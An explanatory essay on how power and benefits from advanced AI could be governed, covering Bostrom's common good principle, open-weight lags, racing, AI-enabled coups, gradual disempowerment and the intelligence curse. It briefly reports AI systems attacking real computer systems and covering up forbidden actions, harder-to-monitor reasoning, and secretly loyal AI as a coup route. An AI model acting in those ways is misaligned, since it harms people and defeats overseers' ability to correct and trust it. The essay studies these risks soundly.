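# After the control problem: how power and benefits from advanced AI could serve the common good

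## What does the question assume about advanced AI and world order?

The governance of advanced artificial intelligence concerns who directs very capable AI systems, under what rules, and who benefits from them. It developed alongside an older concern, the control problem, which is how to make such systems behave as their developers intend. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the control problem to a wide public with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He also holds that solving it would be only a first step, because an AI that does exactly what its owners want could benefit them and leave everyone else out. His common good principle is that superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals.

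### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. For example, a single AGI system could close a company's accounts and plan a chemistry experiment, each about as well as someone trained for it. Because "nearly all" is imprecise, two people can look at the same model and disagree about whether AGI has arrived.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in virtually all domains. A program that only plays chess does not qualify, even if it beats every grandmaster. The breadth matters politically because those domains include persuasion, finance and war, which people use to gain power over one another.

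Bostrom illustrates the control problem with a fable in which some sparrows set out to find an owl chick and raise it as their servant. Only one of them thinks they should first work out how to tame an owl. Most researchers now call the taming "alignment". The governance problem begins once an AI is aligned, because somebody has to decide whom it serves first, and everyone else has to live with that decision.

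An intelligence explosion is a runaway process in which AI improves AI. Suppose a group of AI systems needs twelve months to design a better successor, and each generation does the next redesign in half the time. The stages take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months and so on, so even an endless series of them would take only 24 months. In general, if the first stage takes *T* and each later stage takes a fraction *r* of the time of the one before, the total is *T*/(1 − *r*). Limits on chips, electricity and the speed of experiments would stop the stages from shortening at some point, though a great deal could happen before then. If each improvement is also twice as hard to find as the last, the doubled difficulty cancels the doubled speed. Then *r* is 1, every stage takes twelve months, and progress continues without running away. Much of the dispute about intelligence explosions is over the size of *r*.

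World order means the institutions, rules and balance of power that govern how states, firms and people deal with one another. The United Nations Security Council is a small part of it. Five states have held permanent seats and a veto there since 1945, and the rest of the world cannot outvote them. A large enough lead in AI could change who has the power to block others. The result might be a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, or a multipolar outcome, in which several independent powers hold advanced AI and none dominates.

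### Income, access and power

A promise that AI will "benefit everyone" can refer to three things. People can receive income and goods, such as a cash payment or a new medicine. They can have access to the technology, either by using the systems themselves or by obtaining the chips and software behind them. Or they can share power over decisions about what developers build, who may use it and when to switch it off.

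A retired teacher in a country that builds no AI could receive a generous monthly allowance from a foreign AI fund and free new drugs from her clinic, even though the fund's home government bars her country from using the strongest models. A board she cannot vote for would set the allowance every year and could end it. Her nephew could have an excellent model on his phone but earn less than before, because his former customers have it too and no longer need him. A diplomat from the same country might sit on an international council that approves new models while the people at home get neither money nor access to them.

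Existing products already show the split between access to AI and power over it. Anthropic, a leading American AI company, sells its strongest model in two versions, Fable and Mythos. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), both are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. Users of either version have no say over whether it stays available. Gangwar (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*, recalls that earlier Fable and Mythos models have been pulled because of government directives, which shows that officials had power over a product they did not own.

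Access is also a matter of degree because having a model does not always mean being able to run it. Some developers publish a model's weights, the billions of learned numbers that make it work, so that anyone can download the model and, with the right hardware, run it. Such an "open-weight" model is hard to withdraw once it is published. The weights of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, fill about 1.56 terabytes, and one recommended setup needs 64 or more specialised processors, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Most people who download it cannot run it themselves and must pay somebody who can.

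Income from AI models appears to go mostly to a few companies, even though usage is spread widely. The same article covers a report by Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, with figures from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models. In August 2026, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter were open-weight. Yet companies that keep their weights private took 96% of the revenue from models between May and September 2025. The comparison is rough because the periods are about a year apart.

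Unlike income and access, power over decisions cannot grow for everyone at once, because a larger say for one group means a smaller say for another. Whoever holds that power can usually also cut off both, so even a generous income may not be secure.

### AI in December 2026

Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build the leading models and often overtake one another. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the Intelligence Index, a combined score from the independent tester Artificial Analysis, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. OpenAI's newest model is GPT-6.2 Astra.

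These models do long pieces of expert work. Before its release, Fable 5.2 produced complete designs for three working electronic gadgets, settled two open questions about black holes, and in 30 hours turned the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. An Anthropic engineer also had it design an operating system. More than 1,000 agents, meaning copies of a model that work through many steps on their own, wrote, tested and reviewed code for eight days and produced a system that boots and runs, according to TechRadar's *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’*. Physical work is advancing too. PYMNTS reports that a Google DeepMind robotics model sorted parts on live Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. All of these are technical tasks with results that people can test, so they are weaker evidence of how well a model would run a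 ministry. OpenAI still writes of approaching superintelligence, so even a leading developer does not claim to have it.

Estimates of how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones vary. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. Mozilla's estimate, from data up to 1 September, is 4.4 months. It is based on the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Closed models manage tasks of 8 to 12 hours by this measure, and that length doubles every 5.5 months, so a lag of 4.4 months would put open models at roughly five to seven hours. For each open-weight release, the engineer Sebastian Raschka looked up when a closed model on public sale had first scored as well. The lags were mostly between two and six months, according to a Japanese summary of his December analysis, HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*.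 For Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model on 3 December, the lag was 64 days.

The true gap may be wider. Raschka's method leaves out anything a company uses internally but has not released, and developers can tune a model to tests whose questions are public. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, by Mathur, reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts American and Chinese models six to twelve months apart and the leading American companies only a few months apart. Amodei competes with the Chinese developers, and Mozilla campaigns for open models, so neither is neutral. All of these estimates fall between two months and a year. Even a year is short for a technology this important, though a lag of two months may matter if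 progress speeds up.

Alignment remains imperfect. The best evidence often comes from developers, who have little to gain from admitting problems with their own products. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), written for the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, reports that Claude and other systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions that their instructions ruled out. Supervision is also getting harder. Developers catch much bad behaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. But Mythos 5.2 can solve many more problems than earlier Claude models without writing its reasoning down, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than that of an earlier model.

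Both companies have slowed down in response to such worries. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security. Anthropic moved the start of training for its next model from November to January and reassigned more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, Mathur reports. Anthropic also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Security matters for governance as well as safety, because someone who steals a model's weights is not bound by any of its maker's promises about sharing or restraint.

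Some researchers are much more hopeful. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* describes several, including David Dalrymple of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, who in January cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. One reason for optimism is that models learn from vast amounts of human writing and so pick up a working grasp of human values. Another is that developers release many models in small steps and can correct mistakes between releases. Both points have merit, but a model can understand a rule and still break it, and the cover-ups that Lindsey describes look like examples of this.

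### Premises

The question assumes that superintelligence is possible, and there are serious arguments for this. The philosopher David Chalmers argues that AI can match human intelligence, that developers can then extend it beyond the human level, and that further amplification can carry it far past us. He supports the first step by arguing that the brain is a mechanical system, which other materials should be able to imitate, and that blind evolution has already produced intelligence once. Hardware offers some support for the later steps. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while an ordinary processor runs at about two billion cycles a second, ten million times faster. However, clock speed is a poor measure of thought, since a model may need an enormous number of cycles for a single idea. Some problems also require experiments that take years, no matter how fast an AI thinks.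 The argument makes superintelligence plausible but doesn't establish when it would arrive.

The question also assumes that advanced AI could come fast, which is more contested. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since roughly the summer. He says that AI systems are now helping to build stronger ones across the industry, including at Anthropic, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*. By contrast, the safety researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso, quoted in Transformer, does not expect any single model to give its owner a lead large enough to dominate the world, because new models need huge amounts of capital, improve rather slowly during training and have followed one another smoothly. His evidence comes from years when people did most of the research, so it may not apply when AI does most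 of it.

A lead matters more when redesigns come faster. In the invented series above, a rival four months behind would still be working on the third redesign when the leader finished the last one. If each redesign took a year, the same rival would be only a third of a redesign behind and could catch up or buy something nearly as good.

Bostrom's question also assumes, for the sake of argument, that people can keep control of what they build. OpenAI doubts that alignment alone would ensure this. In an undated statement of principles, it proposes limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, arguing that even a perfectly aligned system "may also be beyond our control" if it is far enough beyond human understanding. The blogger thezvi argues in *AI #197* that once a superintelligence exists, people will face strong pressure to hand decisions over to it, and that nobody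 yet has a good plan for avoiding this. If they are right, control and governance overlap, because a board or parliament that cannot follow what its AI is doing does not really direct the AI, even if its members were chosen under fair rules.

If progress is slow, or stops well short of superintelligence, one project would be less likely to suddenly outrun every government, and a few early choices would be less likely to settle the future for good. Profits would probably be smaller too, leaving less to share. Most of the other questions would remain, because companies and governments already decide who may use the strongest models, and countries without such models already depend on those decisions. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, doubts that our social and political systems are mature enough for the power that AI will bring. Slower progress would give countries time to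 learn from their mistakes, for example by trying a tax or a public fund and replacing it if it fails.

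## Why would controllable AI not be enough?

An AI under perfect control still needs somebody to give it instructions, and Bostrom's argument starts from that person. Call whoever an AI obeys, whether a person, a company or a government, its principal. The argument then runs:

1. If developers solve the control problem, an AI does what its principal wants.
2. The principal may be narrow, unwise or hostile to other people.
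3. What the principal does with a superintelligence may be impossible to undo.
4. Solving the control problem therefore leaves a political problem, which is to decide who directs the AI and who benefits from it.

Even if "alignment" means acting on human values in general rather than on an owner's wishes, as some researchers would argue it should, someone still has to choose those values or how the AI should work them out. According to *Alignment to Evil*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, the developer makes that choice. An organisation that can align a superintelligence can also choose what to align it with, and one without a commitment to the common good will choose whatever its own members think is a good idea.

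Controllable AI could cause harm even if its principal means well. In *Choosing the criteria for choosing*, a chapter of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) supposes that developers can load any value they like into a superintelligence, and asks which one they should pick. No ethical theory has the support of most philosophers, so most philosophers must be wrong. Past generations also held moral beliefs that now look terrible. Cat-burning was popular in sixteenth-century Paris, and law and custom in the American South fully supported slavery until about 150 years before Bostrom wrote. A well-meaning principal who locked in today's moral beliefs would probably lock in some comparable mistake.

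Even developers who chose the right moral theory could still get a lot wrong. If the right theory were hedonism, which holds that only pleasure is good and only pain is bad, they would still have to decide whether two exact copies of one happy brain state contain twice the pleasure, and an AI that could copy minds by the billion would act on their answer.

The permanence comes from what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. Nobody could outvote, outbid or outfight such a holder, so the usual ways of correcting a bad ruler would stop working. Medicine could also remove death as a check on rulers. In *AI Should Provide a Shared Benefit for as Many People as Possible* (Conn, 2018), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy expects advanced AI to help extend human life significantly, and points out that death has been one of the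 main ways power changes hands.

This is also the premise most open to doubt, since researchers such as Garriga-Alonso don't expect any single model to give its owner that kind of lead. The conclusion holds without it, because a principal with a merely excellent AI could still do decades of damage. But the political problem would then be more like the problems countries already have with armies and oil companies, and people would get second chances.

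### How the list of problems grew

*Superintelligence* is mostly about how to make a superintelligence do what people want. Bostrom doesn't turn to what goals people should want it to have until the thirteenth chapter, where he proposes having the AI help work out which values people would hold if they knew more and thought more clearly. The next chapter is more political and covers who sponsors a project, who has a say in its aims and who receives the gains.

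By January 2017, Bostrom was giving the political side of the problem as much prominence as the technical side. In his talk *Interactions Between the AI Control Problem and the Governance Problem*, at the conference that produced the Asilomar principles, a set of guidelines for AI research, he asked what people could do to make a good outcome most likely. He gave three answers: solve intelligence, solve scalable control (control that keeps working as systems get smarter) and solve the governance problem. One slide lists eleven lines of technical research on control, but the slide headed "the AI governance problem" has only three dots under its title.

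Bostrom has since added two more problems. One is how to treat digital minds, which run on computer hardware and might have interests of their own. An early overview he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky already covered both the harm machines might do to people and the moral status of the machines, and in later papers he asks what political rights digital minds should have. The other problem is how a superintelligence built on Earth should relate to any that exist elsewhere. Bostrom calls these possible powers the "cosmic host" and thinks a newcomer might have reason to respect their norms. This is by far the most speculative problem on his list. The problem of digital minds is more immediate, because an AI could serve every human being well while the minds doing the work were miserable.

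His recent interviews still raise the political problem, though with varying emphasis. In Watson's *L'humain pourrait tirer profit de l'IA pendant des milliers d'années* (August 2026), he said that alignment was far from solved and that solving it would leave other dangers. People could use AI for autonomous weapons, cyberweapons or totalitarian surveillance, and the economic gains might not reach most of the population. A few companies or governments controlling the best models could also steer the opinions of billions of people who talk to those models and trust them.

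A month later he put nearly all the weight on alignment. In NDTV's *Artificial Intelligence Sentient, Self-Aware*, he compared a superintelligence to a parent, who can outthink a child and holds the bank account but is no danger to the child because she cares about it. Properly aligned AI systems, he said, could get hold of a drone army and things would still go well "for us". His own argument gives a reason to ask who "us" is. An AI that cares about its principal's citizens, or its principal's shareholders, would be a loving parent to some people and a stranger with a drone army to everyone else. (The article's headline, incidentally, goes well beyond what he said about machine consciousness, which was that it is "not impossible" in some current systems.)

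### The common good principle

Bostrom's common good principle is meant as a first answer to the political problem. It requires a project to benefit all of humanity and to serve widely shared ideals, and a project could do one without the other. An AI that made everybody rich by methods most people find abhorrent would fail the second requirement, while one that strictly followed widely shared ideals but worked only for paying customers in a single country would fail the first.

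Bostrom kept the wording vague on purpose. Responsible people and organisations could adopt it voluntarily, and governments could later write it into laws and treaties, but someone would first have to turn it into specific requirements that outsiders can check. It allows firms to profit. A firm could comply by promising in advance to share only profits above a very high threshold, known as a windfall clause.

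He wanted people to adopt the principle early, while they were still behind what philosophers call a veil of ignorance. People who don't know which position they will end up in have a selfish reason to choose fair rules. Suppose five projects have an equal chance of winning a prize worth 100. Each can expect 20 on average, and an agreement to split the prize equally gives each of them 20 for certain, so a cautious sponsor should sign. Now suppose one project pulls ahead and has an 80% chance. It can expect 80 on average, but would get only 20 if it signed. The agreement is just as fair as before, but the project whose signature matters most no longer has a selfish reason to sign. Sharing with all of humanity leaves the projects with less than sharing among themselves, so self-interest alone supports it only if the prize is so large that a small share is plenty.

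Bostrom also had a practical reason for starting with a norm rather than a treaty or a joint research project. In 2014 few people took superintelligence seriously enough to negotiate a treaty, and a joint project might have brought the technology closer before anyone knew how to control it.

The idea reappears in the 23 Asilomar principles of 2017, which include a common good principle close to Bostrom's and a separate Shared Benefit Principle: "AI technologies should benefit and empower as many people as possible." The word "empower" matters, because a monthly cheque benefits people without giving them any say. In *Joshua Greene Interview* (Conn, 2017), the Harvard psychologist credits Bostrom with the point about the veil and says the real value of the exercise lies in its timing, because most people will happily agree that humanity's most powerful creation should serve everyone until they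 control it themselves. He compares AI to clean air and basic healthcare, which many of us think people are entitled to whether or not they got there first.

Others at the time liked the idea but not the wording. John Havens, who ran an ethics initiative at the engineering association IEEE, told Conn that the shared-benefit principle should apply regardless of wealth or GDP. The philosopher Patrick Lin worried about the phrase "as many people as possible". A rule based on the number of people who benefit can permit serious harm to a small group if enough others gain, and it leaves out people's rights. Bostrom's "all of humanity" is safer on this point, though it leaves open how much each person must get. The Asilomar principles are not legally binding, as Greene concedes.

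Since then, it has become clearer who could build the leading AI system. None of the three leading American companies can be sure of finishing first, so each still has some selfish reason to prefer a fair rule. But most countries already know they will not build the leading system. They would gain from the principle but have little to offer in exchange.

### Openness and the leader's margin

Engineers can't easily solve control while politicians separately solve governance, because the two tasks interfere with each other. Bostrom's 2017 talk illustrates this with openness, which includes publishing scientific results, source code and training data. When the leading developer publishes, its rivals catch up. Bostrom guessed that the leader might be a couple of years ahead in a fairly closed world and a few months ahead in a fairly open one. Complete openness would eliminate the lead, which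 is good for governance because a small group with no lead can't easily keep the benefits for itself.

A close race between developers may make AI harder to control. Suppose that making a superintelligence safe takes six months after it first works. A developer with a 24-month lead could do that work and still be 18 months ahead, but one with a three-month lead would end up three months behind a rival that skipped it. The same problem arises if the safe version of a system is much slower than the unsafe one, because a developer with no lead to spare would fall behind by using it.

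Bostrom adds a third case, which he calls the vulnerable world hypothesis. At some level of technology, attack might become so much easier than defence that any small, reasonably competent group could destroy the world. If so, spreading the technology widely would be fatal even if every copy of the AI obeyed its user perfectly. In 2026 he raised a milder version of this fear, telling NDTV that anyone who has a model's weights can easily strip out its safeguards against, say, helping to design a pathogen. He estimated that open-weight models were a year or two behind the leading models. Most estimates are nearer four months, which leaves less time to prepare defences.

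In 2017 he advised openness for the time being, combined with preparations for a more guarded approach. Leading groups that trust one another would coordinate or pool their research, and would be able to withhold dangerous results until it was safe to share them. They would also credibly commit to sharing "benefits and influence". The plan depends heavily on that commitment, because secrecy gives developers time for safety but also lets a small group take everything. A promise that outsiders can believe would make the secrecy tolerable.

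In practice, the leading American companies keep their model weights private, but Amodei estimates that they are only a few months apart, a gap Bostrom associated with a high degree of openness. So the developers have little time to spare for safety, and the public hasn't gained the access that was supposed to make up for that.

### Is it too early to divide the gains?

An obvious objection is that nobody has solved alignment yet. If a misaligned superintelligence would destroy the gains from advanced AI, working out how to share them looks like a distraction from surviving. It could even make survival less likely, because publicizing how large the gains could be may draw more competitors into the race, and competitors cut corners on safety.

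Waiting also has a disadvantage, because a leader has less reason to sign an agreement once it knows it is winning. Sharing may also make the race less intense. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that people have less reason to fight over who builds the first superintelligence if they will all benefit equally from any project's success. This works for money and medicine if rivals believe the promise, but not for the technology itself, because handing that over shrinks the leader's margin. A guaranteed income would also do little to slow a government that is racing because it fears a rival's army.

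*Better Futures*, from the research organisation Forethought, gives a different kind of reply, based on a short calculation. It expresses the expected value of the future as *S* × *F*, where *S* is the chance that humanity avoids a near-total loss of value this century and *F* is how good the future would be if it did, measured against the best futures we could feasibly reach. If *S* is 0.8 and *F* is 0.1, the expected value is 0.08. Making survival certain would raise this to 0.1, whereas making the future as good as possible would raise it to 0.8. Raising *S* by one percentage point would add 0.001, while raising *F* by one point would add 0.008, eight times as much.

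The calculation shows how much room there is for improvement, but not how much a year of work on either problem would achieve. The two figures are also roughly the author's personal views. Someone who thinks humanity has a 10% chance of surviving, and that survivors would do rather well, will get the opposite answer from the same formula. The calculation is still a good reason not to leave the whole political problem for later, especially since most of the people who could draft a sharing agreement are not alignment researchers.

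### Could an aligned AI leave nobody in control?

Bostrom's argument assumes that someone directs the AI. In *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), OpenAI doubts that alignment guarantees control. If OpenAI is right, there may be no such person, and it would hardly matter who nominally directs the AI.

OpenAI would let developers loosen its proposed limits on superintelligence as safety methods and human abilities improve. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. The company suggests measuring capability with perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity is roughly a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word of a text, so a lower score is better. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing. OpenAI says it would rather never build superintelligence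 than give up control to it.

The parent analogy gives Bostrom a partial answer, since a child may be perfectly well off without being in control. But a child grows up and takes over, and the analogy gives no reason to expect that humanity would. Bostrom recognized this difficulty in 2014, writing that even under a flawlessly benevolent superintelligence, people might resent losing their autonomy. They might prefer one that acts as a safety net in a catastrophe and otherwise lets them fumble along by themselves.

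If nobody can steer the finished system, the political problem arises earlier, while developers are still choosing what the system will care about. It is also more pressing, because they may not get to choose again. OpenAI's limits raise the same problem, because someone has to decide how far beyond human abilities AI should be allowed to go. The company says society must make that decision. It also admits that it makes safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, and that its September pause hurt it competitively. If only one company observed a limit, the main effect would be to put that company behind its rivals.

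### Whose interests does the talk serve?

James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, rejects the terms of the whole discussion. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, published in Noema magazine in December 2025, he argues that talk of superintelligence is itself a way of gaining power. The people who warn most loudly about it are the ones building it. By describing a danger that only they understand, they make themselves indispensable, attract huge investments and put off democratic oversight. Meanwhile the public hears less about warehouse workers whose every movement is timed by an algorithm, or content moderators, mostly in poorer countries, who watch footage of child abuse so that AI systems can learn to filter it.

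He holds Bostrom partly responsible. He says that *Superintelligence* contains no technical AI research and that its tidy classification of possible disasters made speculation look like science. But he credits Bostrom with turning confused fears into a rigorous framework, and he thinks the worst distortions came later, once companies and politicians took up the ideas.

Part of O'Sullivan's case has aged badly. He notes that researchers have been promising human-level AI "in a couple of decades" since the middle of the last century, and he treats superintelligence as purely theoretical. A year later, models were settling open questions in physics and designing working electronics, which makes it much harder to dismiss what they might become. A speaker's motive also doesn't determine whether a warning is true. And the common good principle is an odd fit for AI companies' interests, since it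 implies that their most valuable product isn't really theirs.

O'Sullivan's argument is stronger on what companies do with such principles. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, describes the company's mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and O'Sullivan compares this with the events of November 2023. OpenAI's nonprofit board, which controlled the company, tried to dismiss Altman over doubts about his candour. Employees threatened to leave en masse. Microsoft, the main investor, had no formal control over the board but offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. Altman returned, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board. O'Sullivan concludes that it was always about profit, which seems too strong, since employees can have many reasons for backing their boss. But the episode shows that a board with a public-spirited mission and the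 legal power to enforce it could lose within days to the company's main investor and employees.

O'Sullivan's remedies are closer to Bostrom's concerns than his tone suggests. He wants workers to have a say in the software used to manage them, citizens' assemblies with real authority over contentious uses such as facial recognition, and public or cooperative ownership of key computing resources. He also wants developers to show that a system is safe before deploying it, and international limits on the most dangerous research. He writes that the real question is "who gets to decide what kinds of intelligence we build and sustain", which is much the same as Bostrom's political problem. The main difference is that O'Sullivan wants it answered for systems already in use, and a government could start on that without first settling whether superintelligence is coming.

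## How could obedient AI put power in a few hands?

Even if every AI system does exactly what its principal asks, power could still end up with a few people in at least four ways. One AI project could get so far ahead that nobody can stop it. Leaders could use AI to replace the soldiers and officials who can now refuse their orders. Economies and governments could slowly stop needing people, without anyone seizing power. Governments that depend on AI revenue could lose their reasons to look after citizens.

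### A lead that nobody can catch

A project could gain a decisive strategic advantage by getting a strong AI slightly before its rivals. It would use the AI for AI research to widen or at least preserve its lead, then turn that lead into money, weapons or the ability to break into other people's computers. Eventually its rivals could no longer stop it, and it could prevent them from catching up. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, imagine this happening in a world where cheap machines do almost all human work, including research, and economies plausibly grow several orders of magnitude faster than today.

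Growth that fast turns a small lead in time into a large difference in size. If two economies follow the same path and one is four months ahead, the leader is larger by a factor of 2 to the power 4/*d*, where *d* is the number of months an economy takes to double. If economies double every twenty years, the leader is about 1% larger. If they double every year, it is 26% larger, and if they double every month, it is sixteen times as large.

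Turning a lead in AI into domination is harder than it sounds. The leader would need factories to build weapons, and a rival with nuclear missiles could threaten to use them before the leader had a defence. The leader may also choose not to seek domination. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and it did not try to take over the world.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that there might be a reason to prefer paths that give somebody a decisive strategic advantage. If Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis proved true and countries couldn't agree on controls, a dominant power could take charge of the dangerous technology or watch for anyone trying to misuse it. But a power that strong could do nearly anything else it liked, so the merit of the suggestion depends heavily on who holds the advantage.

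### Staff who cannot refuse

Even a dictator needs many people, such as soldiers to follow orders and officials to collect taxes, and any of them can refuse, leak the plan or work slowly. Company bosses depend on their staff too. OpenAI's employees helped bring Sam Altman back in 2023 by threatening to leave, but that threat would have been empty if AI had been doing most of their work.

Suppose an illegal plan needs 100 people, and each independently has a 2% chance of refusing or exposing it. The chance that all of them go along is 0.98^100, or about 13%. With ten people, it is about 82%. Real people also copy one another, so one public refusal may lead to many more.

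Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove an important protection against coups, which is that ordinary officials may refuse to help. A head of state could replace officials with AI systems that are loyal to him personally rather than to the law. Someone at an AI developer could build a system that appears to serve an army or a ministry but is secretly loyal to that person. Or a small group could keep exclusive access to AI that is better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or weapons design. Their argument applies to established democracies as well as fragile ones, because both depend heavily on officials refusing to help overthrow them.

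Perfect obedience increases the risk that AI will concentrate power in a few hands. The obvious remedies are to build AI systems that refuse plainly illegal orders, let outsiders test them for hidden loyalties, and give several institutions access to the strongest models. But a system that refuses some orders is by design less controllable, and somebody has to decide which orders it should refuse. Whoever can retrain the system can also remove the refusals, so a country would need rules about who may change its military AI, much as it now has rules about who may command its troops.

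### Losing power without a coup

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a slower process, with no plot and no sudden jump in what AI can do. It gives two reasons why economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well. People steer these systems deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. People also steer them without trying, because the systems can't run without human work and thought. For example, a shop sells coffee because customers have money, and most customers have money because somebody needs their labour.

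If AI does the work, people lose their influence as workers, because a strike does little to an employer who doesn't need the strikers. Their influence as consumers also gets weaker, because they have hardly any money to withhold in a boycott.

Power could end up in a few hands even if every AI obeys its owner and nobody wants this outcome, because competition gives owners little choice about what they ask AI to do. A firm that insists on human approval for every decision loses business to one that doesn't. An expert takes years to train, while a firm can copy an AI for the price of the computing power. Governments also tax and regulate human labour far more than AI. Young people may stop learning skills that they expect machines to take over, which would leave employers even more dependent on machines.

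Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies enriched by AI would use their money to influence governments and public opinion, and so grow richer still, even though governments could in principle protect people's incomes. They distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people live well but control a shrinking share of the world's resources. The paper compares this to Indigenous cultures in North America, which have better tools and in some ways livelier art than ever, yet remain marginal within modern states. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities.

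The paper also considers the possibility that this process leaves AI systems in charge rather than a few people, because the systems' work is too fast and complicated for anyone to oversee. But power would probably become more concentrated before then, because owners would keep their legal rights for longer than workers kept their wages.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that every feedback in the story makes matters worse and that society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. In the past, people have organised against technologies, and governments have adopted them at very different speeds. He expects the mere anticipation of very advanced AI to cause serious social conflict, possibly before the technology arrives. This seems right about the early years, while workers can still strike and armies still consist of people. It is less reassuring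 about later years, when people would be losing those means of resistance.

### Governments that do not need taxpayers

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine (2025) apply similar reasoning to the motives of governments and companies. They argue that powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people bring in money and can threaten their rulers' hold on power by voting or revolting. A government funded by income tax, unlike one funded by oil, earns more when its citizens are healthy and educated. Resource-rich countries tend to have slower growth and more poverty, which economists call the resource curse.

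The intelligence curse is the same problem with AI in place of oil. As AI replaces workers, governments lose income tax revenue and turn to taxing AI companies and the firms that use their products. Parents may still want human teachers for their children, but a government gets no return on its spending on schools. Corporate taxes brought in 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, whereas oil brings in about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. Drago and Laine suggest watching whether rich countries' budgets start to resemble those of the oil states.

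They expect AI to be worse than oil in two respects. Oil runs out, which gives rulers some reason to develop the rest of the economy. An oil state also needs people to staff its army and ministries, but AI might do those jobs.

The intelligence curse argument is weakest for democracies. A government that must win elections has a strong reason to look after voters, however little tax they pay. The curse matters most where elections are already weak, or where someone has used AI to weaken them.

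### What oil has done to politics

Oil states have turned out very differently. *The Intelligence Curse* quotes the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea. The two countries had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, slightly above $8,000, and each had the same autocrat for decades. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea it fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog explain the difference by arguing that credible threats of revolt push autocrats to build welfare states, and that Oman's sultan faced such a threat.

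Automated soldiers and police would remove that reason. An autocrat who had replaced his army with AI could treat his people as Equatorial Guinea's ruler did without fearing a revolt.

Researchers still disagree about whether oil entrenches autocracy. Michael Ross compared countries in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) and found that oil exporters tended to be less democratic, even after allowing for differences such as income. Oil money lets rulers keep taxes low, buy support and pay for security forces. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) that such comparisons can mislead, since a country might have been autocratic long before anyone found oil there. They followed individual countries over much longer periods, in some cases from the nineteenth century, and found that growing dependence on oil or minerals did not generally make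 them more autocratic. Ross has since argued that the harm appears mainly from the 1970s onwards, when governments took over their oil industries from foreign companies and began keeping most of the money.

If Ross is right about the timing, it matters a great deal who collects the money from AI. Companies collect it now, and governments get a share through taxes. A country's starting point also seems to matter. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic didn't. Norway, the best-known example, was a stable democracy with an honest civil service before it found oil, and it now has a fund worth more than $300,000 per citizen. On this evidence, AI revenue is most dangerous to countries that already have weak institutions.

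### When does capital take everything?

Part of the worry about people losing their economic importance can be put into a formula. Economists often describe production with a constant-elasticity function:

*Y* = (*aK*ᵖ + (1 − *a*)*L*ᵖ)¹ᐟᵖ

*Y* is output, *K* is capital (such as machines, buildings and computers), *L* is labour, and *a* is capital's weight, a number between 0 and 1. The exponent *p* equals 1 − 1/*σ*, where *σ* is the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily firms swap workers for machines. If wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of equipment and firms respond by using about 20% more equipment per worker, *σ* is about 2.

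In competitive markets, capital and labour each earn what an extra unit of them adds to output. The ratio of capital's income to labour's income is then *a*/(1 − *a*) × (*K*/*L*)ᵖ. Suppose capital starts with 40% of all income and the amount of capital per worker grows:

| Elasticity (*σ*) | Capital's share at the start | With 100 times the capital | With 10,000 times the capital |
|---|---|---|---|
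| 0.5 | 40% | 0.7% | under 0.01% |
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
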